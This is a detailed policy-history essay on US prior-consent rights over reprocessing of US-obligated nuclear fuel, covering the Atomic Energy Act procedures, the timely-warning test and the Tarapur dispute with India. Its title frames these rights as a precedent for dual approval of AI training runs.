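# American consent rights over nuclear reprocessing as a precedent for dual approval of AI training runs

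## How American consent follows nuclear fuel abroad

The United States has supplied nuclear reactors and reactor fuel to other countries since the 1950s, on the condition, among others, that they not reprocess the used fuel without American approval, called prior consent. Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. The United States has often consented, but while the right applies, two governments must agree before anyone separates plutonium from the fuel. Because plutonium can be used in bombs as well as in reactors, American allies and customers have argued with Washington about the right for half a century.

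### Spent fuel and plutonium

Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium. Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, so fuel makers raise the share of uranium-235. In the reactor, some of the uranium-238 atoms capture a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, become plutonium-239. Nearly all of the world's plutonium began this way, because only traces occur in nature. The spent fuel that the operator removes from the reactor is a mixture of leftover uranium, new plutonium and fission products, which are the highly radioactive remains of the atoms that split.

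As long as plutonium stays mixed into spent fuel, a would-be bomb maker needs a heavily shielded chemical plant to extract it. A reprocessing plant does this extraction, usually for civil purposes, because the recovered plutonium can fuel certain other reactors. But the recovered plutonium is also already usable in a weapon. Low-enriched uranium would first need much more enrichment, which means sorting atoms of the same element by tiny differences in weight. Plutonium can be separated from uranium by ordinary chemistry because the two are different elements.

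As a rule of thumb, plutonium makes up about 1 per cent of the spent fuel from a power reactor, though the share varies with the reactor and with how long the fuel stayed in it. Thirty tonnes of spent fuel would therefore contain about 300 kg of plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kg, the approximate amount at which it can no longer exclude the possibility of an explosive device. This figure allows for losses in manufacture, so it is not the same as a critical mass. The 30 tonnes would hold about 37 significant quantities, and an accounting error of less than 3 per cent at the reprocessing plant would be large enough to hide one of them.

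The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn various materials into finished metal components for a weapon:

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
| --- | --- |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months |
| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 1–3 months |
| Plutonium oxide and other compounds, including fresh mixed plutonium–uranium fuel | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium metal | 7–10 days |

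These estimates are deliberately pessimistic. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built its conversion plants, tested its processes and made all the non-nuclear parts of the device. It leaves out the time to move the material and assemble the weapon. The drop between the second row and the third is what matters for American policy. Reprocessing cuts the time needed to turn the plutonium into a weapon from months to weeks, whether the owner means to build reactors or bombs.

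### What the partner promises

Kerr and Nikitin (2026) explain in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for Congress, that any significant civil nuclear export from the United States, meaning reactors, their critical parts or their fuel, first requires an agreement for cooperation under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. This "123 agreement" sets the terms for sales but doesn't commit anyone to make them. Congress has 90 days of session to review it before it takes effect. Kerr and Nikitin list 26 such agreements, including one with the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) that covers 27 countries.

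Congress set the minimum content of these agreements in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Earlier agreements varied. The one at issue in the Tarapur dispute, for example, called for a "joint determination" by both governments that safeguards would work. The Act requires every new agreement to contain nine guarantees unless the President grants an exemption, in which case Congress must vote to approve the agreement. The list is in the part of the U.S. Code that opens with *Effect of international arrangements*, and two of its paragraphs create the consent rights.

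Under paragraph (a)(5), the partner guarantees that transferred material and facilities, and any "special nuclear material" (a legal category that includes plutonium) produced through their use, will not go to unauthorized persons or leave its "jurisdiction or control" without "the consent of the United States". A shipment of this kind to another country is called a retransfer.

Under paragraph (a)(7), the partner guarantees that it will not reprocess or enrich certain material "without the prior approval of the United States". The guarantee covers material that came under the agreement and any material "used in or produced through the use of" material or facilities that did. If the covered material is plutonium, highly enriched uranium or irradiated material, the partner also needs approval to alter it "in form or content" in any other way.

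Those last words give the American right most of its reach. The 300 kg of plutonium in the example was made inside a foreign reactor, not exported from America. If the original fuel was American, the plutonium is still material "produced through the use of" a transferred material, so the partner needs approval to separate it. If only the reactor is American, the fuel is material "used in" a transferred facility, and the partner still needs approval. The sale of one reactor under an agreement with this wording therefore gives Washington a say over every load of fuel used in that reactor, whoever supplied it.

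Unlike the other paragraph, paragraph (a)(5) includes only "produced through the use of" and not "used in", so foreign uranium that has merely passed through an American-supplied reactor can be shipped without American consent, but the plutonium produced in it cannot. Spent fuel contains both, so in practice the uranium also needs consent until reprocessing separates it from the plutonium.

Officials call material with these conditions on it US-obligated. The obligation is recorded in the accounts and stays with the material when it crosses borders. In 2020 the Department of Energy proposed to let uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, go from Port Hope in Canada to a plant in the Netherlands. The shipment contained 5,250 tonnes of natural uranium. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2020), the government's official gazette, the material would fall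 under the American agreement with Euratom once it reached the Netherlands. The department said the same about smaller shipments to the Netherlands and Germany in the Federal Register (2022). Washington thus approved the material's move from one agreement to another, with no gap between them. Waste can need approval too, and a Federal Register notice that the department signed in December 2022 covers the alteration of US-obligated material on its way to a national disposal site.

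Other suppliers keep their own labels. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) accounts for "Australian Obligated Nuclear Material", and the same material can carry both Australian and American labels. Suppose that a utility in a third country buys Australian uranium and loads it into an American-supplied reactor. The uranium then carries Australian conditions because of its origin and American conditions because of the reactor. If Australia's agreement with that country also reserves consent to reprocessing, the utility needs approval from Australia, the United States and its own government.

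Paragraph (a)(7) restricts what happens to certain material, but it does not forbid the partner from building a reprocessing plant or running unobligated fuel through it. Some partners have accepted stricter limits. The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2009 to have no reprocessing on its territory, but Kerr and Nikitin point out that Congress has never made that a general requirement. Only safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the IAEA mainly carries out, are expressly guaranteed by statute to continue after the agreement ends. Paragraph (a)(7) contains no such guarantee, so whether the consent right survives depends on what the two governments wrote into the agreement.

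### How Washington decides

Congress created a procedure for exercising American consent rights in 1978, in section 131 of the Atomic Energy Act, titled *Subsequent arrangements* in the U.S. Code. A subsequent arrangement is a specific approval or contract under an existing agreement for cooperation, and consent to reprocessing is the most sensitive kind.

In 2025, for example, Australia wanted to send 186 spent fuel assemblies from its OPAL research reactor to the French reprocessing plant at La Hague. They contained about 425 kg of US-obligated uranium and 4.0 kg of plutonium, according to the department's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2025) in the Federal Register. The plutonium share, about 0.9 per cent, is close to the rule of thumb for power-reactor fuel, though research fuel is different enough that the match means little. The whole shipment contained half of what the IAEA calls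 a significant quantity of plutonium.

The partner starts the procedure by requesting approval. The United States promises "timely consideration" and says it will try to decide faster when the two sides have already written the conditions for approval into an agreement that Congress has reviewed. Congress told the agencies to set one another deadlines for their views, but no deadline binds the final decision. Silence does not count as approval, so a partner still waiting after a year has no more right to proceed than one that was refused.

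The Secretary of Energy makes the decision but needs the concurrence of the Secretary of State, who can therefore block an approval. The Energy Secretary must also consult the Secretary of Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors and nuclear exports. They can object and delay an approval, but they cannot block it. If any of the four thinks that the arrangement "might significantly contribute to proliferation", State must write an unclassified assessment of the safeguards and peaceful-use assurances, normally within 60 days, and the Energy Secretary may not go ahead until it is finished.

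The Energy Secretary then publishes a notice in the Federal Register with a written finding that the arrangement will not be "inimical to the common defense and security", and at least 15 days must pass. For reprocessing, for retransfer to a third country for reprocessing, and for later retransfers of more than 500 grams of the resulting plutonium, the Secretary must also send the foreign affairs committees of both houses a report with the reasons for the approval and wait for 15 days of "continuous session". Kerr and Nikitin explain that weekends count towards the 15 days but long formal adjournments do not, and that the count starts again if Congress ends its final session. In an emergency, the President can substitute 15 calendar days.

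In the Australian case, an official signed the notice on 30 April 2025 and the gazette published it on 8 May. The approval could take effect on 23 May at the earliest, if the congressional waiting period had also ended. The two periods may overlap, so the formal wait can be as short as about two weeks. In a difficult case, most of the delay comes earlier, while the departments are deciding. Congress does not vote on the approval. Members can protest or pass a law against it during the waiting period, and if they do nothing, the approval stands.

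### Timely warning

Before the United States approves reprocessing, Congress also requires the Secretaries of Energy and State to judge that it "will not result in a significant increase of the risk of proliferation" beyond the risk at the time of the request. Among all the factors, they must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would have timely warning of a diversion, well before the country in question could make the material into an explosive device. The test is about non-nuclear-weapon states, since such a warning matters much less when a country already has the bomb.

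How would one apply this? The clearest account comes from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which at the time audited the executive for Congress. Senator John Glenn, the Senate floor manager of the 1978 Act, suspected that the Reagan administration was waving approvals through on political grounds, and he asked for a legal opinion. In GAO's *B-219816, Jan 28, 1988*, the lawyers borrowed an analysis by Leonard Weiss, a member of the Senate staff, which reduces the test to a subtraction and a comparison:

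warning time = conversion time − detection time

Conversion time is how long the country needs to turn the diverted material into an explosive device. Detection time is the delay between the diversion and its discovery. The warning is timely if warning time is longer than reaction time, which is how long diplomats need to mount a response that could stop the project.

Suppose a diversion takes ten days to discover (an illustrative figure; the conversion times below come from the IAEA's ranges). If the country took spent fuel and needs 60 days to make weapon components, the United States has 50 days to act. If it took plutonium oxide and needs 14 days, the United States has four. If it took plutonium metal, the components may be finished by the time the diversion is discovered. The IAEA's figures are only a benchmark, because the legal test requires an assessment of the particular country,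 including its plants, its specialists and the form and amount of the material. But those details hardly change the pattern. On a purely technical reading, it is difficult to see how a country that holds separated plutonium could ever pass the test.

In 1977, as GAO recounts, the House committee working on the bill wrote that conventional reprocessing could not be relied on to give more than a few days or weeks of warning. It therefore failed the committee's standard of timely warning, which that draft made an absolute condition of approval. The Carter administration objected that the wording would rule out every form of reprocessing and wreck the negotiation of new agreements. As a compromise, Congress made timely warning the foremost of several factors instead of a condition, and added a clause saying that it did not intend to prohibit reprocessing "permanently or unconditionally". According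 to the Senate report, a request might succeed even with no timely warning if other factors were strong enough. The factors it listed were the country's commitment to non-proliferation, its security ties with the United States, the stability of its government, its military position and its energy resources.

The remaining dispute was whether political considerations should count towards timely warning. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission held that timely warning was essentially a technical question and that politics belonged only in the wider judgement about risk. The departments of State and Energy answered that warning can also come before a diversion, because American intelligence would probably notice the plans in an open, friendly country. On that view, detection time is in effect negative, and warning time can exceed conversion time by months. A close ally with plutonium in store can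 then pass a test it would fail if warning came only after a diversion.

GAO accepted the departments' reading as legally permissible. It added that political judgements may bear on how early Washington would learn of a diversion, but cannot replace a technical assessment of how fast the country could build a device. By that standard, it found the Energy Department's reports to Congress on two plutonium shipments from France poor. The department had used almost identical language for both shipments, though one was going to Switzerland and the other to Japan, and had said little more about warning than that effective IAEA safeguards were in place. GAO considered safeguards only one factor in judging whether warning would be adequate. This seems right, because safeguards help detect a diversion sooner but don't affect how long a country would need to turn the plutonium into a device.

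Under the full test, the Energy Secretary must make a finding before he may approve. He need only "attempt to ensure" comparable conditions if the plant had processed power-reactor fuel before 10 March 1978, the day the 1978 Act took effect, or had been the subject of an American approval to do so. Approval was therefore easier to obtain for fuel going to an established plant than to a new one, which most disadvantaged partners that had not yet built plants.

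All of this assumes a decision on a specific proposal. The test is harder to apply to the later practice of programmatic consent, in which Washington approves a whole programme for decades ahead. GAO addressed that problem in a second opinion about Japan.

### In what sense there are two keys

A dual key is any arrangement that permits an act only if two separate authorities approve it. Prior consent fits this definition, but more narrowly than the image of two officers at a console suggests.

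Reprocessing US-obligated fuel requires the approval of two national governments. The partner country decides whether it wants to reprocess at all, and the United States cannot force it to. If the United States refuses consent, reprocessing that fuel is unlawful under the agreement. The wording can treat the two governments equally. The draft agreement with Japan that GAO examined in *B-230201, Feb 29, 1988* allows reprocessing "if the parties agree", without saying which party is asking. In practice, the partner has to ask permission to run a plant on its own soil, which causes much of the resentment in the nuclear cases.

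GAO also stressed in the Japanese opinion that prior approval means a determination made before the partner acts. A power to monitor the partner and suspend the arrangement if things go badly is a different and weaker power, because the plutonium may already have been separated from the fuel by then.

The IAEA can neither grant nor withhold American consent to reprocess US-obligated fuel. Its inspectors verify that nobody has diverted a significant quantity of material and that no plant has separated plutonium without declaring it, and the agency draws its conclusions at the end of the year. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency could conclude for 75 states that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. Washington learns a good deal about a partner from such findings and uses them in its judgement about timely warning, but even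 a state with a clean record needs American consent to reprocess the fuel.

No device in the fuel or the plant prevents reprocessing without American consent, so an operator with a working plant and a stock of spent fuel could start at any time. The United States relies on the partner's promise and on the accounts that record which material is obligated, and the Euratom case shows how little of that material American officials could trace themselves.

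The United States backs its consent right with the threat of sanctions. Kerr and Nikitin explain that section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the United States to stop nuclear exports to a country that the President finds has materially violated its agreement for cooperation, although the President can waive the cut-off. Congress also required most agreements to include a right to demand the return of transferred material, but the required right applies only if the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Unapproved reprocessing is neither, so the United States can demand material back for that breach only where negotiators added that right, as they did with Japan. The common sanction is therefore the export cut-off, which hurts a partner only to the extent that it still wants American fuel and parts.

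## The Tarapur dispute with India, 1963 to 1993

India had good reason to fear an export cut-off because it had agreed with the United States in August 1963 to run the power station at Tarapur, near Bombay, only on American enriched uranium and the plutonium made from it. General Electric supplied the two reactors, and the US government lent India $80 million to build them. The agreement also gave the United States a say over reprocessing, but its wording was looser than Congress would require from 1978. The two governments argued for years about what the wording meant and never settled it. Meanwhile the spent fuel stayed in storage, although India had a working plant that could have reprocessed it.

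### What the clause allowed

The IAEA reproduces the agreement in *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971). India owned the fuel it bought. When the spent fuel needed reprocessing, Article II.E allowed India to do the work in Indian plants "upon a joint determination of the Parties" that the safeguards in Article VI "may be effectively applied". India could not change the fuel's form or content until the fuel reached such a plant.

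Because the determination had to be joint, India could not certify its own plant. But the two governments had to determine only whether safeguards would work there. The clause did not mention whether reprocessing was wise, whether India needed the plutonium or what India was doing at its other nuclear sites. India therefore held that the finding was technical and that Washington could not refuse it on policy grounds. Washington held that India could not reprocess until the United States had joined in the finding. The wording was consistent with both positions, and the disagreement was over which reasons the United States could give for refusing. That question hardly comes up under the "prior approval" of the 1978 Act, since a government can withhold approval for almost any reason. Japan's agreement had a similar clause.

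India's case grew stronger over time. In January 1971 the two governments and the IAEA signed a trilateral agreement, and the IAEA took over the American inspection rights at Tarapur. According to *Stopping the Indian Bomb* (Milhollin 1987), the IAEA concluded in 1980 that it could safeguard PREFRE, India's plant for reprocessing power-reactor fuel, and signed an agreement with India to that effect. By 1987 PREFRE was separating plutonium under inspection from the fuel of the Canadian-built Rajasthan reactors. India argued that if the IAEA could safeguard Rajasthan's plutonium there, it could also safeguard Tarapur's, and that Washington therefore had nothing left to determine.

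Under the trilateral agreement, the IAEA could tell both governments whether its safeguards would work at PREFRE, but it could not make the joint determination on behalf of the United States. Section 12 transferred the American rights under paragraphs B and C of Article VI, which cover design reviews, records, inspectors' access and exchanges of material. The joint determination is in Article II, and section 4 left the two governments' other rights and obligations unchanged.

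Milhollin, a law professor who argued the American side, thought Washington could honestly have voted no. PREFRE produced plutonium oxide, which a country could turn into weapon components within weeks, but he cited an estimate that the IAEA would need six months to evaluate a discrepancy and bring it before its Board of Governors. He put the plutonium in Tarapur's spent fuel at about 1,300 kg in 1987, so a measurement error of 1 per cent, the theoretical limit of accuracy, would let India divert 13 kg unnoticed. An error of 10 per cent, which he thought possible in practice, would let it divert 130 kg, or about 16 of the IAEA's significant quantities. He also cited a Bombay newspaper's report of October 1983 that 6 kg of plutonium was missing at PREFRE and that India had kept this from the inspectors until they demanded details.

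The argument from delay applies to every conventional reprocessing plant. By that standard the two governments could never have made the joint determination, and it is hard to believe they wrote a clause about reprocessing in India that could never take effect. Timely warning also entered American law only in 1978, so Washington could not easily read it back into a text of 1963. The measurement errors are a better objection, because they concern the plant in question and India could in principle have reduced them. The United States probably did have a veto, but a narrower one than it claimed. It could refuse until the accounting at PREFRE met a reasonable standard, but not merely because it had turned against reprocessing.

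India could also have avoided the clause by using Article VI.C, which let it withdraw Tarapur plutonium from the agreement if it gave notice and substituted an equal amount of other plutonium. The two governments would have had to agree on the quantities and measurements. But India would have gained little, because each kilogram it freed at Tarapur would have put a kilogram from elsewhere under safeguards.

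### The 1974 test and the fuel supply

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and called it peaceful. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The United States had supplied the heavy water that the reactor needed to run on natural uranium. International inspectors covered Tarapur but not CIRUS. According to Milhollin, the State Department said in 1976 that it could not "conclusively" establish the plutonium's origin, but admitted that CIRUS had started up with only American heavy water. In 1974 India also promised to use Tarapur's plutonium only for the station's own needs.

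The test still disrupted the fuel trade. The Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981) records a debate in the lower house of India's Parliament, in which the foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, recounted the history. Shipments were first delayed in 1975, when Washington changed its internal procedures. One member put the delays at between 20 and 104 weeks. The two sides agreed on a delivery schedule in 1976, but Congress then passed the 1978 Act, which made full-scope safeguards a condition of further fuel exports. The IAEA already inspected Tarapur, but India would have had to open all its other peaceful nuclear plants to inspection as well to get fuel for the station. It refused. Rao argued that a 1978 law could not retroactively change a 1963 treaty.

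The agreement supports him more strongly than he claimed. In Article V, the United States promised to let American companies export equipment for Tarapur, subject to American laws and licence requirements, but that article expressly excludes the enriched uranium. Article II covers the fuel. There the United States promised to sell all that the station required, "as needed", and did not make the sales subject to American law. Unless the separate sales contract did so, the 1978 Act gave American officials a domestic legal reason to stop the fuel but did not release the United States from its promise to supply it.

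### The votes of 1980

According to ThePrint, President Carter overruled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in April 1978 and ordered the sale of more than eight tonnes of enriched uranium to India. Two larger applications then ran into difficulty under the new law.

Congress had written a grace period into the Act. The full-scope requirement would apply to licence applications filed after 10 September 1979, and to older ones if the first export would come after 10 March 1980. The two Tarapur applications met the filing deadline, as they dated from September 1978 and August 1979, but neither had a licence in March 1980. The State Department argued that the applications were still exempt because the applicant could reasonably have expected to receive the licences before March. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in a paper on the licences, found this reading inconsistent with Congress's intent.

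India stood to lose its fuel partly because of delays by American agencies, which had been slow to answer one another. *Application of Sections 127 and 128 of the Atomic Energy Act*, a memorandum by the commission's general counsel (Bickwit, 1980), notes that the executive branch sent more information about one of the applications on 7 May 1980. The commission had asked for it in July and October 1979.

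The commission voted unanimously against both licences. Carter could override it by executive order, but Congress could then block the order by a vote of both houses. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Brzezinski passed on Representative Jonathan Bingham's warning that the House would very likely reject the licences if Carter submitted them together. Bingham suggested sending only the older one, or sending them separately. Carter sent both, and in his message of 19 June, *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (1980), he authorized the export of 39,718 kg of low-enriched uranium, roughly two years' supply.

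The foreign affairs committees of both houses voted to disapprove the sale, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sale of A-fuel to India in congressional turndown*. The full House did the same on 18 September, by 298 to 98 according to the State Department's official diplomatic history (*Editorial Note*), or 298 to 97 according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980). The League, an environmental group that scores members of Congress on their votes, confused Tarapur with CIRUS when it wrote that India had made its bomb from earlier shipments of nuclear fuel.

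Before the Senate voted, Carter telephoned several wavering senators from Air Force One. The resolution of disapproval failed on 24 September by 46 votes to 48, with six senators not voting, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Proliferation* (1980). Newspapers reported the same count as 48–46 "to approve". If two of the 48 had changed sides, Congress would have blocked the fuel.

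Carter worked hard to keep fuel going to India, even though it had tested a bomb and refused his new conditions, partly because he wanted to show that the United States was a reliable supplier. The United States also stood to lose its say over the reprocessing of fuel it had already supplied. In June 1980 Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher told a House committee that if Congress blocked the new fuel, India would very likely consider itself free of its obligations. It might then reprocess the American fuel and use the plutonium at Tarapur. Samar Mukherjee, a Communist member of the Lok Sabha, read the chamber a press report of this testimony as proof of American motives.

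After the vote, the White House said in *Shipment of Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980) that the result would help its talks with India about safeguards on all Indian facilities. India never agreed to those safeguards, and it received only one of the two fuel shipments. Two years later, Rao told Parliament that the other had still not arrived.

### French fuel under an American agreement

In April 1981 an Indian delegation went to Washington to ask what would happen next. The Americans offered no hope of further fuel and suggested, as one possibility, an "amicable termination" of the agreement. Several members of the Lok Sabha wanted India to leave the agreement at once, and Mukherjee argued that termination would free India from all its obligations. Rao preferred to wait, and told the house that even if the agreement was ending, it had to end decently.

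By July 1982, Tarapur's operators were running the station at reduced power to make its fuel last, as Prime Minister Indira Gandhi explained in a written answer to the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (1982). That month, the United States proposed that France take over the fuel supply and that the 1963 agreement otherwise stay the same. France had no law like the 1978 Act, so it could sell India the fuel without demanding full-scope safeguards.

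The deal nearly failed over what would happen after 1993. In October 1982, Rao told the Rajya Sabha (*Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant*, 1982) of two disagreements with Washington about the 1963 agreement: whether India could reprocess the fuel, and what would happen when the agreement expired. France, he said, had "no difficulty" with reprocessing but wanted some safeguards to continue after 1993. India had refused the United States this condition and would not accept it from France. Piloo Mody, an opposition member, thought it "somewhat childish" to keep insisting on an agreement that the other side had plainly decided not to carry out.

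The governments exchanged notes at the end of November. According to Milhollin, the United States gave up its right to supply Tarapur, India gave up its right to American supply, France agreed to complete the deliveries, and the rest of the agreement remained in force, including the reprocessing clause. The notes left the dispute about 1993 unresolved. The first French shipment arrived in May 1983. Milhollin also reports that France had agreed to follow American instructions on reprocessing, which seems to differ from what Rao had told Parliament. Both accounts can be right if France had no objection of its own and left the decision to Washington.

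India thus got its fuel without opening its other plants to inspection, and the United States kept its claim over the spent fuel without breaking its own export ban. Milhollin doubted that the arrangement complied with the ban. He argued that if France was only performing an American duty, the United States was still cooperating with a country that refused full-scope safeguards, which the 1978 Act seemed to forbid.

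Washington lost leverage, because it could now threaten India's fuel supply only by asking France to stop deliveries. Milhollin believed that France would have to comply, but nobody tested this. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984) urged the United States to make the request at once and have the French fuel suspended until India promised to honour its obligations after 1993. Once the last shipment had arrived, there would be nothing left to withhold. According to Milhollin, American policy in 1987 was still to continue the supply and hope that India would change its position.

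### Whether the consent right outlived the agreement

The agreement took effect on 25 October 1963, and Article X provided that it "shall remain in force for a period of thirty (30) years". India concluded that all its terms would end in October 1993, including safeguards, the promise of peaceful use and the American say over reprocessing. The State Department held that these obligations were inherent in peaceful cooperation and would last as long as the material did.

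At first sight, the text of the 1963 agreement favours India. No article provides for any duty to survive expiry, and the trilateral agreement with the IAEA was to last only for the term of the 1963 agreement. The drafters had also considered how the agreement might end. Under Article VIII, if the parties failed to agree on IAEA safeguards and one of them terminated early, the United States could demand its material back in return for payment. The drafters included no similar provision for the end of the thirty-year term.

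Milhollin responded by working out what India's reading would mean in practice. Uranium shipped in 1987 would go into the reactors in 1989, come out in 1992 and cool until 1993, so its plutonium would be free of every restriction almost as soon as anyone could handle it. India could store all its spent fuel until the agreement expired and never need American approval to reprocess it. It could then use the plutonium for bombs or give it to anyone it liked. He argued that no American government could have meant to sell reactors on such terms, and that India could not have thought one did. He concluded that the thirty-year term, which was also the expected life of the reactors, limited only the commitment to sell and buy fuel.

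This argument is persuasive about the promise of peaceful use. In Article VII India guaranteed that it would not use the transferred material for weapons, and the guarantee makes little sense if it lapses while the material remains. But the argument is much weaker for consent to reprocessing. Article II.E required the parties to determine whether the safeguards in Article VI would work. If those safeguards had ended, they had nothing to determine. If the safeguards continued, India could keep its promise, and the IAEA could verify it, without any American say over reprocessing. The IAEA was already inspecting Rajasthan's plutonium at PREFRE on that basis.

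The 1978 Act supports the same conclusion, since it expressly extends only the safeguards guarantee beyond the end of an agreement. Perhaps Congress merely wanted to remove doubt about safeguards. Still, of the obligations that Washington claimed would survive 1993, the duty to obtain its consent had the least support in the text.

India could also have argued that the United States had released it from its obligations by failing to deliver the fuel. The best evidence is in Article VI, where India stated that it accepted the provisions on equipment "in consideration of the fact" that Tarapur would run only on American fuel. Milhollin himself relied on the rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that a material breach by one side entitles the other to end or suspend a treaty. He applied it to a breach by India, but it could apply equally to a supplier that stopped supplying. India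 may well have had grounds to leave the agreement between the end of the American shipments and the French settlement.

India never used the American failure to supply fuel as grounds for leaving the agreement, and it gave up the chance to do so in the settlement of 1982. In November 1978 Prime Minister Morarji Desai told the Rajya Sabha (1978) that the United States had not violated the agreement. In 1981 Rao said that the United States was violating it, but he still wanted to continue on the terms that had applied until 1978. In October 1982 he insisted that the agreement remained in force, and India then took French fuel under it. After that, India could hardly claim that the earlier interruption had cancelled its own duties.

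No court ruled on the dispute. The International Court of Justice could have heard the case only if both governments agreed, and Milhollin saw no reason for India to agree. When a member of the Lok Sabha proposed in 1981 that India sue the United States there, Rao answered that India did not want to go to any court.

### What happened to the spent fuel

An Indian delegation that included the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission returned on 7 October 1993 from a last round of talks in Washington with the two sides still deadlocked, as Kanavi (1993) reported in *Business India*. The agreement's thirty-year term ended on 24 October, and the French supply arrangement ended the same month. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, said that the existing arrangements would continue until the end of the year as an "interim measure" and that India would have to negotiate a new deal to get more fuel, according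 to a wire report that Sikh Heritage Education reposted.

In August 1982 a member of the Lok Sabha (1982) put the spent fuel at Tarapur at about 320 tonnes. This may be somewhat high. The two annual shipments of 1980 were about 20 tonnes each, and at that rate the station would have needed sixteen years to use 320 tonnes, longer than it had been running, although it may have used more fuel in its early years. The agreement set an upper limit by capping American sales at 14,500 kg of uranium-235, which at the usual enrichment of about 2.4 per cent corresponds to roughly 600 tonnes of fuel over the whole thirty years.

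Milhollin projected that Tarapur's spent fuel would contain about 1,800 kg of plutonium by 1993, enough for 225 bombs at 8 kg each. The rule of thumb that spent fuel is 1 per cent plutonium gives a higher figure, 3,200 kg for 320 tonnes alone. His lower figure is plausible because some of the fuel had spent only a short time in the reactors and so contained less plutonium. The plutonium in such fuel also has a larger proportion of plutonium-239, which bomb makers prefer. Milhollin thought a tenth of the stock might be weapon-grade or close to it.

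India does not appear to have reprocessed any of the American-supplied fuel. The plutonium that PREFRE separated under inspection in the 1980s came from Rajasthan, and the Tarapur fuel was still awaiting reprocessing in 2010. Indian ministers never renounced the right to reprocess it. Gandhi told Parliament in July 1982 that the government would decide "at the appropriate time", and a month later a junior minister said it would act when the time was ripe.

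The wait disrupted India's plans for its spent fuel more than it strained the country's budget. Indian policy treated reprocessing as the only destination for spent fuel. The Lok Sabha Standing Committee on Energy's *Nuclear Plant Safety and Spent Fuel Management* (1994) describes a plan in which fuel spends up to five years at the reactor and generally no more than 10 to 15 years in storage altogether. By 1994 the oldest Tarapur fuel had been waiting for about two decades. The government told the Rajya Sabha (2022) that Tarapur was among the sites with facilities to store spent fuel until it is reprocessed. Such fuel must be kept in steel-lined pools at least ten metres deep, and operators must cool and filter the water and monitor the radiation throughout. This storage costs money, but probably little compared with the cost of losing the power station.

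India also lost the use of the plutonium. In 1981 members of Parliament talked of fuelling Tarapur with mixed plutonium and uranium, and Rao assured them that India had tested its alternatives to American fuel. Milhollin thought India had little civil use for this plutonium. He wrote that India's other reactors produced more than enough for its experimental breeder reactor, and that mixed fuel for Tarapur would cost far more than low-enriched uranium. If he was right, India gave up little by waiting.

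### What restrained India

India owned the fuel and had the plant and the specialists to reprocess it. The United States could not have taken the fuel back, at least not quickly. Milhollin notes that there were too few shipping casks and that the railway from Tarapur to Bombay had limited capacity.

Tarapur's need for enriched uranium was probably the strongest restraint on India. India could not make the station's fuel itself, and the likely foreign suppliers followed common guidelines against undercutting one another if a buyer broke its safeguards. Reprocessing without American agreement would have given the United States grounds to ask France to stop deliveries, so India had a strong reason not to reprocess the spent fuel while French fuel kept arriving.

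The American financial threats were weaker. A breach would have entitled the United States to immediate repayment of the Tarapur loan, of which India still owed $45.8 million in the mid-1980s. If India failed to pay, Washington could also suspend about $248 million in current aid and call in about $2.4 billion of older loans. But India could avoid these further penalties by paying the $45.8 million, and it received about $2 billion a year in aid from all sources, so even Milhollin, who wanted a confrontation, did not expect much from this remedy. He saw more leverage in advanced technology, since India was allowed to buy between $1 billion and $2 billion of it from the United States in 1984–85.

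India's view of itself as the injured party also mattered. "We have not violated any part of the Agreement", Rao told the Lok Sabha in 1981, and he was careful to ensure that any breach would be American. India refused new nuclear conditions even when refusal was expensive, and once left a finished reactor at Madras idle for two years because imported heavy water would have come with restrictions. But it generally tried to keep the promises it had already made, as it read them. If it had reprocessed the Tarapur fuel over American objections, it could no longer have argued that only the United States was in breach.

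Until 1993 India could also expect to gain by waiting, because on its own reading the American consent right would end when the agreement expired that year. India still did not reprocess the fuel after October 1993, most likely because it needed foreign uranium and any supplier would have looked closely at what it did with the plutonium from the previous agreement.

India had said that it would need nobody's permission from 1993, but the United States did not agree to Indian reprocessing until 2010, and then only in two new plants that India had yet to build. According to *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010), the old Tarapur fuel would also have to wait for one of those plants.

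## Tokai Mura and approval one request at a time, 1977 to 1987

Japan's agreement with the United States had much the same reprocessing clause as India's, but Japan was a close ally, and its new plant was almost finished when President Carter took office in January 1977. American officials had urged Japan in the late 1960s to build this pilot plant near Tokyo, according to the State Department's briefing paper *US Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility* (November 1980). Construction had begun in 1971, according to World Nuclear News's report on the plant's decommissioning, and a French company supplied the technology. Carter put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely and asked other countries to pause as well.

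Japan imported 75 per cent of its energy from Middle Eastern oil states and hoped to replace some of it with plutonium, mainly in breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they use. Ryukichi Imai, an adviser to the foreign ministry, admitted to American officials that plutonium was not yet an economic fuel, but he wanted Japan to keep learning how to extract and burn it, alongside the United States, the Soviet Union and the European Community. The National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018) collects declassified documents on the dispute, including Imai's account. In these papers, American officials worried about precedent, because if Japan could reprocess American fuel, Brazil, Pakistan and India would ask for the same. The papers do not show whether the officials suspected Japan of wanting a bomb.

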